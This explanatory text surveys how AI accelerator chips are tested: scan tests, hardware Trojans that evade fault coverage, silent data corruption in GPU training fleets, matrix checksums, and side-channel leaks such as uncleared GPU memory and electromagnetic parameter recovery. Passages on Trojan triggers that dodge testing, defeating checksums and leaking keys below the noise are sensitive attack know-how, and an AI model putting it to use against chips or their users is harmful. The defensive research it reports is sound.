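An accelerator's identical cores need identical patterns, so the tester can send each pattern once and the chip can distribute it to them. Siemens describes a system that also sends the expected responses. Each core compares its results with them and records a pass or a fail, so testing many identical cores takes only slightly longer than testing one. *A Scalable & Cost Efficient Next-Gen Scan Architecture* (Mangilal, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) describes NVIDIA's own method, which delivers scan data over the chip's high-speed links. If a test combines the results of many cores, engineers need extra information to work out which one failed.

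Manufacturers need to know which processors on a die work because a die with a few bad ones is still worth selling. NVIDIA's H100 die has 144 processors that contain Tensor Cores, but the main server version uses 132. If each processor had an independent 97% chance of being good, about 1% of dies would have 144 good ones, while more than 99.9% would have at least 132. Manufacturers use the factory test results to decide which processors to switch off. Two chips of the same model can therefore have different processors switched on, and both still contain the circuits that are switched off.

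Power limits how many cores the tester can run at once. Accelerator packages draw 300 to 2,000 watts, and scan patterns can switch many more gates at once than ordinary programs do. The resulting surge in current lowers the voltage inside the chip and slows its gates, so a good chip may fail the test. Automatic test pattern generation (ATPG) software can limit the switching, and testers can activate the cores in groups, but the test then takes longer.

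System-level tests have the same specification problem as the matrix-unit proofs. An IBM engineer told Semiconductor Engineering that the many number formats make the exact expected results harder to establish.

Because a tester cannot touch the wires between dies inside a package, circuits at the ends of a link test them by sending known bits across and checking what comes back. If a wire is broken, the chip can often reroute its signal through a spare. Spares are useful because each memory stack has 1,000 or 2,000 data wires.

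Electronic Design's *When AI Meets HBM* lists several stages at which manufacturers test the memory. They test the logic die at the bottom of the stack, the memory dies before stacking, the finished stack and the finished package. In the package, the logic die has to test the memory above it. A thorough test of even a modest amount of memory takes a couple of seconds, so the company that assembles the package has to choose between speed and coverage.

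### Why a Trojan can pass every test

Software derives the fault list from the intended netlist, so the list omits any circuit that the foundry adds. Suppose someone adds gates to the small circuit above that flip y when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1. None of the four patterns uses that combination of inputs, so the chip passes with 100% fault coverage. Four more patterns would cover all eight combinations here, but the earlier calculation showed that covering every combination for a 64-bit trigger is impractical.

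Scan chains are of limited help in finding a Trojan because the attacker can leave its flip-flops off the chain, so the tester can't set or read them. For example, a Trojan triggered by three bytes in order stores its count in those flip-flops.

If the Trojan was already in the design, the tests may even activate it without anyone noticing. ATPG software treats the Trojan's gates like any others. To check whether the trigger's output is stuck at 0, it searches for a pattern that makes the trigger fire and carries the effect to an output. The tester would then activate the Trojan in every chip. Because the expected response comes from the same netlist, chips with a working Trojan would pass and those with a broken one would fail.

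### Tests aimed at rare signals

A tester who suspects the foundry can try to generate patterns that set off unknown triggers. Most published methods assume that the attacker builds the trigger from rare signals, which almost always have the same value. The tester simulates the clean netlist with random inputs, notes which signals take one of their values less than, say, 10% of the time, and looks for patterns that force several of them to their rare values at the same time.

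With 150 rare signals, there are about 20 million ways to choose four. The search is practical because one test pattern can cover many of these combinations. *MERO* (2009) is designed to activate every rare signal many times, in the hope that some pattern will activate the right combination. *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans* (Lyu and Mishra, 2021) looks for large groups of rare signals that a single pattern can activate together. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to find such groups, then a SAT solver to turn each group into a pattern.

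Gohil and colleagues compared several methods by inserting 100 random Trojans with four-signal triggers into each test circuit. The table gives the percentage of triggers that fired.

| Circuit | Gates | Random patterns | Commercial ATPG | Lyu and Mishra | Gohil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2670 | 775 | 10 | 27 | 100 | 100 |
| c7552 | 3,513 | 10 | 4 | 73 | 85 |
| s15850 | 2,412 | 3 | 3 | 79 | 81 |
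| s35932 | 4,736 | 99 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| MIPS processor | 23,511 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 97 |

The commercial tool did poorly because it tries to detect each fault with as few patterns as possible, and it used only 796 on the MIPS processor. The same kind of software can search for triggers if it is given a different list of faults. In *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*, Jayasena and Mishra turn each rare signal into an artificial fault. If a signal is rarely 0, they ask for a test that would reveal it stuck at 1, because such a test has to set it to 0. On one encryption circuit, this activated every rare signal at least 1,000 times, while *MERO* never activated some of them.

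The high detection rates depend on all these Trojans using rare signals. An attacker could instead combine 64 ordinary signals, each of which is 1 in half of all random patterns. None of them would be on the tester's list of rare signals, but all 64 would be 1 together only once in 2⁶⁴ patterns. Rubin is also more than a million times larger than the largest circuit in the table. Testers could work through an accelerator block by block, but they would still need a clean netlist and scan access. *MERO* also excludes triggers that depend on analogue conditions such as temperature.

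Buyers usually have no netlist, so *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an open-source processor that runs the same or similar instructions. It identifies events that are rare in the open design, such as a particular kind of memory fault while another operation is pending, and has a language model write programs to cause them. These programs activated over 80% of triggers built from the rarest 5% of events in two other small processors, which stood in for bought chips. NVIDIA has not published the RTL of its GPUs, so a buyer would have to find a substitute that has the same rare events. Activating the trigger is also not enough to detect a Trojan that leaks a key without changing the program's results.

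### Test access and secrecy

Scan chains let a tester read almost every flip-flop, including those that hold encryption keys or model parameters. An attacker with the same access could run a chip's encryption for a few clock cycles, switch to scan mode, shift out the intermediate values and calculate the key from them. *Enhancing Test Efficiency through Automated ATPG-Aware Lightweight Scan Instrumentation* (2025) cites defences going back to 2007. A chip can erase its secrets before it enters scan mode, scramble the scan data unless the tester supplies a password, or permanently disable the chains after the factory tests.

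Permanently disabling the scan chains protects secrets best, but it prevents anyone from using the chains to find defects that appear later. According to Mitra and colleagues, NVIDIA, Intel and Amazon all have systems for running scan tests on chips after they leave the factory, and the security of such tests needs attention. A buyer who wanted to use scan tests to look for Trojans would need both the password and the netlist. The maker has good reason to refuse both, because together they would expose the design and make it easier to extract secrets from other customers' chips.

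## Why do chips that passed their tests still compute wrong results?

Some defects cause errors only under particular conditions, and others develop after months of use. A chip can therefore pass every factory test and still give wrong results in a server. These errors usually cause silent data corruption, because the program keeps running with the wrong number.

### Defects that appear only sometimes

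A defective chip can compute correctly for some inputs and incorrectly for others. Suppose a 4-bit adder has a poor contact on the wire that brings the carry into its leftmost column, so this carry arrives late. The adder still computes 5 + 1 = 6 (0101 + 0001 = 0110) correctly, because no carry goes into the leftmost column. To compute 7 + 1 (0111 + 0001), the carry has to pass through every column. If it reaches the leftmost one after the clock tick, the register stores 0000 (0) instead of 1000 (8).

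Whether the carry is late also depends on the chip's voltage and temperature. Heavy work can cause the same voltage dips that slow a chip's gates during scan tests, and temperature changes the speed of both transistors and wires. A contact good enough to pass the factory's tests may therefore still make the carry late in a hot, busy server.

Chips also age. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Stress tests before deployment caught 25% of the cases. Another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. The vendor attributed the failures to heavy computation, which gradually changes the resistance of the circuits. Some of the late cases may be old defects that no program had triggered before, but the error rate of a defective GPU typically rose over time, which suggests ageing.

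Most large memories store extra bits, called an error-correcting code, that let the hardware detect and repair a flipped bit. Network links have similar checks. Amazon's *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* notes that these techniques do not cover every hardware block. They also cannot help if an adder produces the wrong sum, because the memory then computes a valid code for the wrong number.

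### From a few processor cores to fleets of GPUs

Google and Meta drew attention to the problem in 2021 with reports about ordinary processors. Google's report, *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021), describes "mercurial" cores, which occasionally compute wrong results but otherwise seem fine. Google found a few such cores per several thousand machines, and Meta saw a similar rate.

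Meta (2025) still cites a case in which one of its data-processing programs lost some rows of a database. Before decompressing a file, the program calculated its size, which for some files meant computing 1.1⁵³ and dropping the decimals. The answer is 156, but one core always returned 0, so the program treated the file as empty and skipped it. The same core computed 1.1⁵² correctly.

SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, puts the rate of faulty devices in large fleets at about 1,000 per million, ten times the makers' target of 100 per million for commercial chips. Google reports a higher rate of 5,000 per million over its chips' lifetimes. Neither figure measures how often a faulty chip makes an error.

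*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites early figures from Meta and Google for AI training. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large count, from 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training jobs at ByteDance. There were 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days, which is close to the older figures. But Meta counted only errors that interrupted the job, and 15 of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused no visible failure, so the true number during the Llama 3 run could have been much higher.

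NVIDIA simulated silent data corruption by inserting stuck-at faults into the gates of a data-centre GPU and running 63 small programs, which took over three million hours of simulator time (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*). Only about 1% of the silent corruptions produced infinity or "not a number", the values that training software commonly watches for. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip events changed just one bit, although flipping a single bit is a common way to imitate a fault in software. Stuck-at faults describe real defects poorly, so the exact percentages may not apply to real chips.

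### Training a model on faulty machines

Ma and colleagues studied real hardware faults by pairing 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks with healthy ones and training the same model on both machines in each pair. The software fixed the order of every operation, and all the healthy machines produced bit-identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from a fault.

They first tested single operations. After each main block of the model's layers, they compared the two machines' values and overwrote the faulty machine's values with the healthy one's, so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 faulty machines made errors in this test. On the worst, 2.9% of the values from one type of block were wrong, while another machine got only a few values in 10¹⁵ wrong. The errors often came in bursts. On several machines, the wrong values in the worst step were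 off by an average of more than a thousand times the correct value.

Next, they let errors build up within a training step but restored the correct parameters afterwards. They compared the gradients (the lists of numbers that determine how each parameter will change) with the correct ones. The largest difference on any machine was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

Finally, they trained for 2,500 steps without any corrections. The loss, which measures how wrong a model's predictions are, stayed nearly identical on healthy and faulty machines, but the parameters drifted apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its parameters drifted about as fast as those on most of the other faulty machines, even though the machines' error rates differed enormously. A few errors seem to be enough to make the parameters diverge, and further errors then matter little.

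Hardware faults that change the course of training are often harmless. Ma and colleagues also gave an existing 7-billion-parameter model further training on six sets of questions. On one set, most models trained on faulty machines disagreed with the healthy machine's model on at most 6.2% of the answers, less than the 6.7% that changed when the training data was shuffled differently on a healthy machine. But on one faulty machine the loss jumped suddenly near the end of training, and the resulting model got every question wrong. That machine's model also scored zero on another set.

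These results probably understate how often the machines make errors in normal use, because the comparisons slowed the chips down and chips under less load made fewer errors. One machine rarely made errors when the team checked every block, but made them at every step when the team checked only the gradients. However, each faulty machine ran the whole model, whereas in a large training run it would do only a small share of the work.

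### Testing chips in service

The simplest defence is to keep testing chips after installation. Meta (2022) recommends both testing machines during maintenance, which means waiting until they leave service, and running short tests alongside normal work, which can slow that work down. Google's *SiliFuzz* (2021) uses software simulators of processors to generate test programs and compares the results from many cores.

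These tests miss many defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostics, which take hours, on eight machines with known faults and detected two of them. All eight had passed strict stress tests before entering service, so the sample contains only faults that are hard to find. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, hardware tools found 30% of the defective GPUs and a popular stress test found 20%.

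A general test may never use the faulty circuit in a way that triggers the error. Zheng and colleagues examined four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication. One failed only in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, another only in 64-bit arithmetic, and all four gave correct results in the 16-bit formats common in AI. Some GPUs failed only for inputs within a certain range. The rarest fault appeared in about one in 100 million repeats of the work that had triggered it, so a test with a million repeats would have a 99% chance of missing it.

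ByteDance therefore reruns the actual training work. When a job behaves strangely, Zheng and colleagues' system divides the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data and compares short fingerprints of the values that pass between groups of GPUs. Once it finds the suspicious group, the job can continue without those machines, usually within an hour, while engineers look for the faulty GPU. The system has identified 40 defective GPUs. It also found 100% of the GPUs in the comparison above, but that figure is generous because nobody knows how many faulty GPUs never caused an alarm. It caught 91% of the faults that the team inserted.

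### Computing everything twice

Running every calculation on two chips would catch almost all accidental errors, but it would double the cost. Large training jobs use many groups of chips that hold copies of the same model and work on different data. Ma and colleagues suggest a cheaper check, in which one spare group repeats the work of a different group at each step. With 100 groups, this would add about 1% to the hardware and check each group once every 100 steps.

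Some duplication adds no work because training software already discards many intermediate values to save memory and recomputes them later. Lei and colleagues' system, Aegis, compares fingerprints of the original and recomputed values. This found 12 of the 18 incidents, including one in which a bit in the GPU's memory had flipped and the error-correcting code did not detect it.

Repeating a computation on the same GPU reveals a fault only if the two results differ. Every fault that Lei and colleagues found was intermittent, though this may be partly because they looked for differences between repeats. But a faulty core at Meta returned 0 for 1.1⁵³ every time, and Zheng and colleagues had a GPU that got every 64-bit matrix product wrong.

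### Checksums for matrix products

Matrix multiplication has a cheaper check that does not require repeating the work. Let

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The product is

C = AB = [19 22; 43 50].

Its rows add up to 41 and 93. The same sums can be computed without C. Add up each row of B to get 11 and 15, then multiply A by this column:

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
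3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If C = AB and w is a column of ones, Cw contains the row sums of C and must equal A(Bw). For example, if a row should add up to 93 and a fault turns its 50 into 54, the row adds up to 97 and the check fails.

Checking the columns as well locates the error. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying the row (4, 6) by B gives 62 and 72, the correct column sums of C. With the fault, the second column adds up to 76. Row 2 and column 2 both add up to 4 too much, so the wrong entry is where they cross, and subtracting 4 from it corrects it.

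For n × n matrices, the full product takes n³ multiplications, while computing A(Bw) takes only n². At n = 4,096, the check adds one multiplication for every 4,096 in the product. The actual overhead is higher because the chip also adds up the entries of C and saves data for a possible recheck. Aegis slowed training by 1.6% on average with row checks and by 2.4% with row and column checks. ByteDance checks only a sample of the products, which reduced the total overhead in production to 0.86%.

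Rounding makes faulty results hard to detect. Training often uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits. Between 128 and 256, it can represent only whole numbers. If a row has 4,096 entries of about 200, rounding shifts each entry by up to 0.5 and the row's sum typically by about 18. A faulty entry that is wrong by 10 would not stand out. If the engineer sets the alarm threshold low enough to catch it, healthy chips will set off the alarm constantly.

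Ma and colleagues had this problem. In bfloat16, their checksums raised false alarms on healthy machines. In 32-bit arithmetic the false alarms stopped, but the checksums regularly flagged only one of the faulty machines. They suspect that many errors were too small to cross the threshold, that the extra work reduced the load on the chips, or that the errors occurred outside matrix multiplication. Zheng and colleagues' data fit the last explanation, since the first error appeared in ordinary matrix multiplication on only 17% of their GPUs.

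Aegis partly solves the rounding problem by adding up the 32-bit running totals inside the matrix units before the chip rounds them to bfloat16. In tests with artificial faults, errors had to be roughly 10,000 times larger for sums of the rounded outputs to detect them about as well. If a sum looks suspicious, Aegis repeats that part of the calculation and compares every bit of the two results.

Integer arithmetic has no rounding, so the two sums must match exactly. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) uses this to find the row, column and exact size of an error without a threshold. A false alarm can then happen only if the check itself goes wrong. The method works only for models that run in integer formats.

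Simple checksums are also weak against an attacker who knows them. Adding 4 to two opposite corners of C and subtracting 4 from the others gives [23 18; 39 54]. Every entry is wrong, but the rows still add up to 41 and 93 and the columns to 62 and 72. A Trojan could make this change, though an accidental fault rarely would. Multiplying the entries by random weights before adding them would help. With weights 2 and 5, the first row should give 2 × 19 + 5 × 22 = 148, but the altered row gives 136. The Trojan must not be able to learn the weights in advance, and a separate, trusted chip must do the checking.

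### When correct runs disagree

Two runs on healthy chips often give slightly different results by default, so a bitwise mismatch doesn't prove that a chip is faulty. The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, and a GPU may add numbers in whatever order its processors finish. When thousands of GPUs add up their gradients, a failed network card can also change the route of the data, and therefore the order of the additions.

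The resulting differences can hide a fault. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training configuration on 64 healthy GPUs, on 64 GPUs including one defective one, and on 128 healthy GPUs. Doubling the number of GPUs changed the loss more than the defective GPU did.

Engineers can keep the order of the additions, the random numbers and the pattern of communication the same from run to run. At ByteDance, this changed the time per training step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%, but the company had to rewrite some of its software. The two runs being compared must also use the same programs and settings, on chips that round in the same way, which successive generations of NVIDIA GPUs do not.

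If exact agreement is impossible, the examiner has to decide how large a difference to accept. One of ByteDance's defective GPUs made average errors of less than 0.001 in 32-bit matrix products, which a loose tolerance would let through. An attacker who knew the tolerance could deliberately keep errors within it.

### Fault or sabotage

Even a confirmed mismatch does not reveal its cause. One of Aegis's alarms came from a software bug that made the training program read invalid data and write past the end of a block of memory. A hardware fault can also look like a software bug, and engineers can spend weeks looking for a bug that does not exist. In another ByteDance case, a GPU filled in a table incorrectly and the program crashed a few lines later, where the code was correct.

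A malicious circuit (a Trojan) with a rare trigger could make a chip behave much like ByteDance's defective GPUs. Those GPUs made errors only in certain operations, number formats or ranges of values, sometimes extremely rarely, and their temperature, clock speed and error counters looked normal. Sabotage can also be a physical defect, like the deliberately thinned wire in the first section.

The number of affected chips is a better clue. Accidental defects usually differ from chip to chip, so if many chips make the same mistake on the same input, the cause is more likely to be the design, the masks or the software. But an honest design mistake, such as the Pentium division bug, also affects every chip. And if every chip gives the same wrong answer, comparing them reveals no mismatch. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot resolve such a case by majority vote. They consider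 it unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and independent. That assumption is reasonable for accidents, but not for an attacker who can change every chip. Chips from another supplier would be less likely to share the flaw.

If only one chip is affected, repeated tests can at least narrow down where the fault is. Lei and colleagues noticed that one GPU's wrong results formed a regular pattern, mostly in groups of four neighbouring entries, and traced them to a single matrix unit. The ordinary arithmetic circuits next to it handled the same inputs correctly. Learning whether wear, dust or a person caused the fault would require examining the circuit itself, and operators have little reason to do that when they can repair or replace the part. Ma and colleagues, for example, only borrowed the faulty machines they studied, which then went to repair and back into service.

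## How are leaks measured on a working chip?

An examiner looks for leaks on a working chip by measuring runs that differ only in the secret. A non-interference proof makes the same comparison mathematically, but the measurements also cover physical effects that the design files leave out, such as electromagnetic emission.

The right measurement depends on how the secret might escape. Customers who share a chip or server may learn about each other through uncleared memory, a cache or a link between chips. Someone with a probe or antenna can measure the chip's power use or emissions without running any software on it. A hardware Trojan can be built to transmit secrets in a signal that looks like noise.

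### Memory that nobody clears

The simplest leak test is to write a recognisable value with one program and look for it with another. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) did this with local memory, the small, fast memory inside a GPU's processors. One program filled it with a marker, such as the number 123, and a second program then read whatever was there. The researchers tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the marker on GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm.

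On one AMD desktop GPU, about 5.5 megabytes leaked each time a GPU program ran, adding up to 181 megabytes per query to a 7-billion-parameter language model. This was enough to reconstruct the model's answers, apart from a few repeated, missing or wrong words.

Finding the marker proves that there is a leak, but a test that doesn't find it is only weak evidence that there is none. Sorensen and Khlaaf saw only zeros on their Imagination GPU, but Google later found the leak on other Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA confirmed that its devices were not affected, possibly because researchers had found similar leaks on its GPUs years earlier.

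Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination released fixes for at least some devices. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that stops programs from running in parallel and clears registers between them. AMD began releasing it in May 2024 and was still adding products in 2025. The products include data-centre accelerators such as the MI300X. The mode slows down shared GPUs and is off by default, so an up-to-date driver is no evidence that a particular server is safe. Each type of memory also needs its own test, since AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* reports the same kind of flaw in the GPU's main memory.

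### Hardware that two customers share

Clearing memory does not prevent leaks between two programs that use the same hardware at the same time, because one can slow the other down. To test for this, an examiner runs a known workload in one place and watches for changes in another.

In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) studied NVLink, the link between NVIDIA's GPUs. They sent known amounts of data across it and recorded which of the GPU's performance counters changed. Some counters covered only the user's own traffic, but others gave the total for all users. From these totals, they could identify with about 98% accuracy which of 18 programs another user was running.

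Blocking the counters would not have been enough, because the timing of transfers also leaks information. In another test, Zhang and colleagues used only the timing of their own transfers to identify which of 50 cartoon characters a victim was rendering. They scored over 83% on a measure that combines missed and false identifications, against 2% for guessing. They also found a leak between two virtual machines with separate GPUs, but they had set up both machines themselves inside one rented Google Cloud server, so the test doesn't show that Google puts two customers in that position. The GPUs were old models, the P100 and V100.

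NVIDIA's newer GPUs can be split into partitions meant to isolate customers from each other. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) tested these partitions on the GH200, which combines a processor with a Hopper GPU. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each block of the processor's memory and moves busy blocks closer to the GPU. Activity in one partition changed when blocks moved in the other, just as it did without partitions, so the partitions must share the counters. Delays in these moves could also be used to estimate how many tokens a language model was processing, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

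NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It replied that the leak is coarse and that customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues object that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink, which seems to answer the second point. Whether the leak's coarseness makes it harmless depends on what the customer wants to hide. Knowing a prompt's length is very different from knowing its words, but a customer who was promised isolation may want to hide both.

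Giving each customer a whole GPU removes these shared counters, but GPUs in one server still share the memory attached to the main processor. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a program on one GPU that timed its own reads from that memory. The reads slowed down when a second GPU wrote to many places in the same memory.

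Song and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time. The signal disappeared when they switched off the hardware that translates the GPUs' memory addresses, and returned when they switched it back on. Reads slowed by hundreds of nanoseconds when the two GPUs used the same memory controller. With separate controllers, the difference was less than one nanosecond, which suggests that separating them could be a simple defence.

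They could rank the lengths of another customer's model outputs almost perfectly from the timing (a correlation of 0.99). For some models, they could also tell refusals from ordinary answers with up to 95.5% accuracy. The method failed on about a third of new runs. They also found no usable leak in a production serving system that moved its data in short bursts, so the risk depends heavily on the software.

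Two cooperating programs can pass secrets through hardware they share. Song and colleagues sent 20 bits per second this way, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent about 8,500. At the higher rate, a 256-bit encryption key takes 0.03 seconds to send, but a gigabyte of model parameters takes 11 days.

Some timing leaks come from the arithmetic itself. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack that timed shortcuts like the zero-skipping in the earlier multiplier example to predict how a model had classified its input. Saving power can also cause leaks. NC State (2025) reports one in AMX, the AI accelerator inside some Intel processors, and traces it to the chip powering up its parts only when a program needs them.

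### An accelerator that reads too much

Attackers can get data from some accelerators without careful timing. In phones and other small devices, the accelerator often reads and writes memory directly but has no information about which memory each application is allowed to access. A malicious application may therefore be able to make the accelerator access memory that the application itself cannot. Security researchers call this a confused deputy attack.

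Danduri and Machiry (2026), in *Speed Kills*, looked for this flaw in seven accelerators, from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. They used a language model to help analyse the accelerators' software, by reading it and by watching it run. The attack was feasible on six of the seven, affecting more than 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices. The vendors acknowledged the work. Danduri and Machiry propose checking the accelerator's requests when needed, which added about 15% to running time in a simulation.

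The missing check in NVIDIA's NVDLA was a similar flaw, since the module had no way to identify who had sent a command. A t-test on power measurements would be of little use for detecting either flaw, because the data leaves through the hardware's normal connections.

### Fixed inputs against random ones

Noise makes physical leaks harder to detect. An examiner records a trace, a series of measurements of the chip's power use or emissions during one computation. A single trace rarely reveals anything, so the examiner collects thousands and looks for a statistical difference.

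The standard method is test vector leakage assessment, described by Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015), in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*. It was designed for encryption chips. The examiner records one group of traces with the same input every time and another with random inputs, mixing the two so that a slow change in temperature affects both. For an accelerator, the examiner can fix or randomise the model's parameters instead. At each point in time, the examiner then computes Welch's t:

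t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average measurements in the two groups, s₁² and s₂² are their variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces. The top of the fraction is the difference between the two averages, and the bottom is the typical difference that noise alone would cause. If t is above 4.5 or below −4.5, the chip fails. Without a leak, noise produces such a value at a given point about seven times in a million.

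Suppose that at one point the probe records an average of 100.08 millivolts for the fixed input and 100.00 for random inputs, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. With 5,000 traces in each group, the result is:

t = 0.08 / √(4/5,000 + 4/5,000) = 0.08 / 0.04 = 2.0

The chip passes. With 50,000 traces in each group and the same averages, it fails:

t = 0.08 / √(4/50,000 + 4/50,000) = 0.08 / 0.0126 = 6.3

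Collecting ten times as many traces multiplies the t-statistic by about 3.2, the square root of ten, so even a tiny leak will cross the threshold with enough traces. *Rosita* (2019) reports that security level 3 requires 10,000 traces and level 4 requires 100,000. This chip would probably pass at level 3 and fail at level 4, even though it leaks equally in both tests.

### What a pass means

A pass means that the test found no difference with the inputs, number of traces and equipment used. *Rosita++* (2021) warns that another fixed input or more traces could still reveal a leak. *POLARIS* (2025) treats a chip that passes as protected "with 99.999% confidence", which is misleading because that percentage is how often a leak-free chip passes at a single point. The leaky chip in the example would pass the 10,000-trace test more than 99% of the time.

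The basic test also looks at each moment separately and compares only averages, so it can miss leaks in chips that use masking, a defence that splits a secret into random parts. Suppose a chip stores a secret bit s as a random bit r and a second bit, r XOR s, and handles the two at different moments. Each bit is 1 half of the time, whatever s is, so the averages do not change. But the two bits always match if s is 0 and always differ if s is 1, so a test that combines the two moments can detect the leak. *Leakage Assessment Methodology* (Schneider and Moradi, 2015) extends the t-test to such combinations. For neural networks, *Beyond TVLA* (2026) proposes the Anderson-Darling test, which compares whole distributions instead of averages.

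False alarms become a problem in long traces. An oscilloscope that takes 20 billion samples per second records a million points in 50 microseconds. At seven false alarms per million points, a leak-free chip would almost certainly fail. The examiner can raise the threshold, and the table does this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of points. The middle column assumes that the noise at each point is independent.

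| Points tested | Chance that a leak-free chip fails at 4.5 | Threshold for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 7% | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 49% | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 5.7 |

Another solution is to repeat the test. Jun and Rohatgi (2013) fail a chip only if t exceeds 4.5 at the same point in two independent sets of traces. The chance of a false alarm across a million points then falls to about 1 in 20,000. Either rule makes weak leaks a little harder to detect, so the examiner needs more traces.

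A fail means that the measurements depend on the data, but not necessarily that an attacker can recover the secret. Someone then has to find out how much the dependence reveals.

### What GPUs emit

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, took this further step on NVIDIA hardware. They started with the Jetson Orin Nano, a small module whose GPU has no metal cover. To find the places that leaked most, they held an electromagnetic probe over different parts of the chip and used t-tests to compare measurements for fixed and random inputs, then for fixed and random parameters.

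They then recovered all 288 parameters in the first layer of a small image-recognition network running on the Tensor Cores. This took roughly 100,000 to 300,000 traces on average, compared with millions in an earlier attack on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. The conditions favoured the attack because the researchers chose the inputs and set most of them to zero, so that each result depended on one parameter at a time.

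They also recorded a desktop GPU, the RTX 4090, while it ran the small language model Llama 3.2 1B, with an antenna 25 centimetres away and then a metre away behind glass. In these recordings, the t-test detected a dependence on the input with 50,000 traces, and on a single parameter with 300,000. Detecting that one parameter has changed is much easier than reading out a billion of them, so this result suggests a risk but does not show that the model can be stolen. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, presents an attack that recovers inputs from the emission of Google's Coral Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices.

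Data-centre accelerators should be harder to measure, because they sit under cooling equipment in noisy servers and do far more work in parallel. But their makers do not promise to protect against this kind of measurement. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the threat models for commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks.

### Circuits that transmit on purpose

A Trojan can leak data through a signal the chip sends deliberately, as well as through accidental emissions. In 2013, Yu Liu, Yier Jin and Yiorgos Makris demonstrated this on a manufactured chip that encrypts data and sends it by radio. The Trojan leaked the 128-bit key by changing the radio signal slightly, within the range that normal manufacturing variation causes. The infected chips met every specification and passed the usual production tests. But when the team measured 40 chips, a statistical comparison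 of their transmitted power could separate the infected ones from the clean ones.

A more carefully designed Trojan can leak a signal weaker than the noise. In *Trojan Side-Channels* (2009), Lang Lin and colleagues used FPGAs to test small circuits that leak a key this way through their power use. The circuit combines each key bit with a long series of random-looking values, +1 and −1, which only the attacker knows. Suppose each sample contains a signal of 0.01 units and noise of about 1 unit. The attacker multiplies a million samples by the known series and adds up the results. The signal grows to 10,000 units but the noise only to about 1,000, so the attacker can read the key bit.

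An examiner who does not know the series can't do this. The t-test may also miss the signal if the series is at a different place in each trace, because its positive and negative values then cancel out in the averages. If the Trojan has not yet been triggered, there is no signal.

### Comparing a chip with a golden one

An examiner can instead look for the added circuit. Its gates draw power even if they only monitor for a trigger, and its wires slightly change the chip's emission. The examiner runs the same program on a suspect chip and on chips believed to be clean, then looks for a difference larger than the normal variation between chips.

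Dakshi Agrawal and colleagues proposed this in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). To find golden chips, the examiner measures a few chips from the batch, then takes them apart to check that they match the design. If they do, their traces become the reference for the rest of the batch. In simulations of encryption circuits, the method detected Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit.

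Real chips are harder to measure than simulated ones. In *Hardware Trojan Detection by Delay and Electromagnetic Measurements* (2015), Xuan Thuy Ngo and colleagues measured the electromagnetic emissions of a set of FPGAs. After allowing for variation between the FPGAs, they estimated a better than 95% chance of detecting a Trojan larger than 1.7% of the original circuit. That threshold is 340 gates in a circuit of 20,000 gates, about the size of a realistic Trojan, but it would be 170 million gates in an accelerator with 10 billion.

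Nobody appears to have shown that side-channel signals can reveal added circuits on a chip as large as a modern accelerator. *ShadowScope* (2025) uses these signals to validate GPUs, but it checks how programs run.

### A few hundred gates among billions

A rough estimate shows how hard it would be. Take an accelerator with 10 billion gates that draws 1,000 watts, and assume that all gates draw the same power. Each gate then uses 0.1 microwatts, and a Trojan of 300 gates uses 30 microwatts. If the power of clean chips varies by 5% because of small differences in manufacturing, the typical variation is 50 watts. The signal-to-noise ratio is:

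0.00003 watts / 50 watts = 0.0000006

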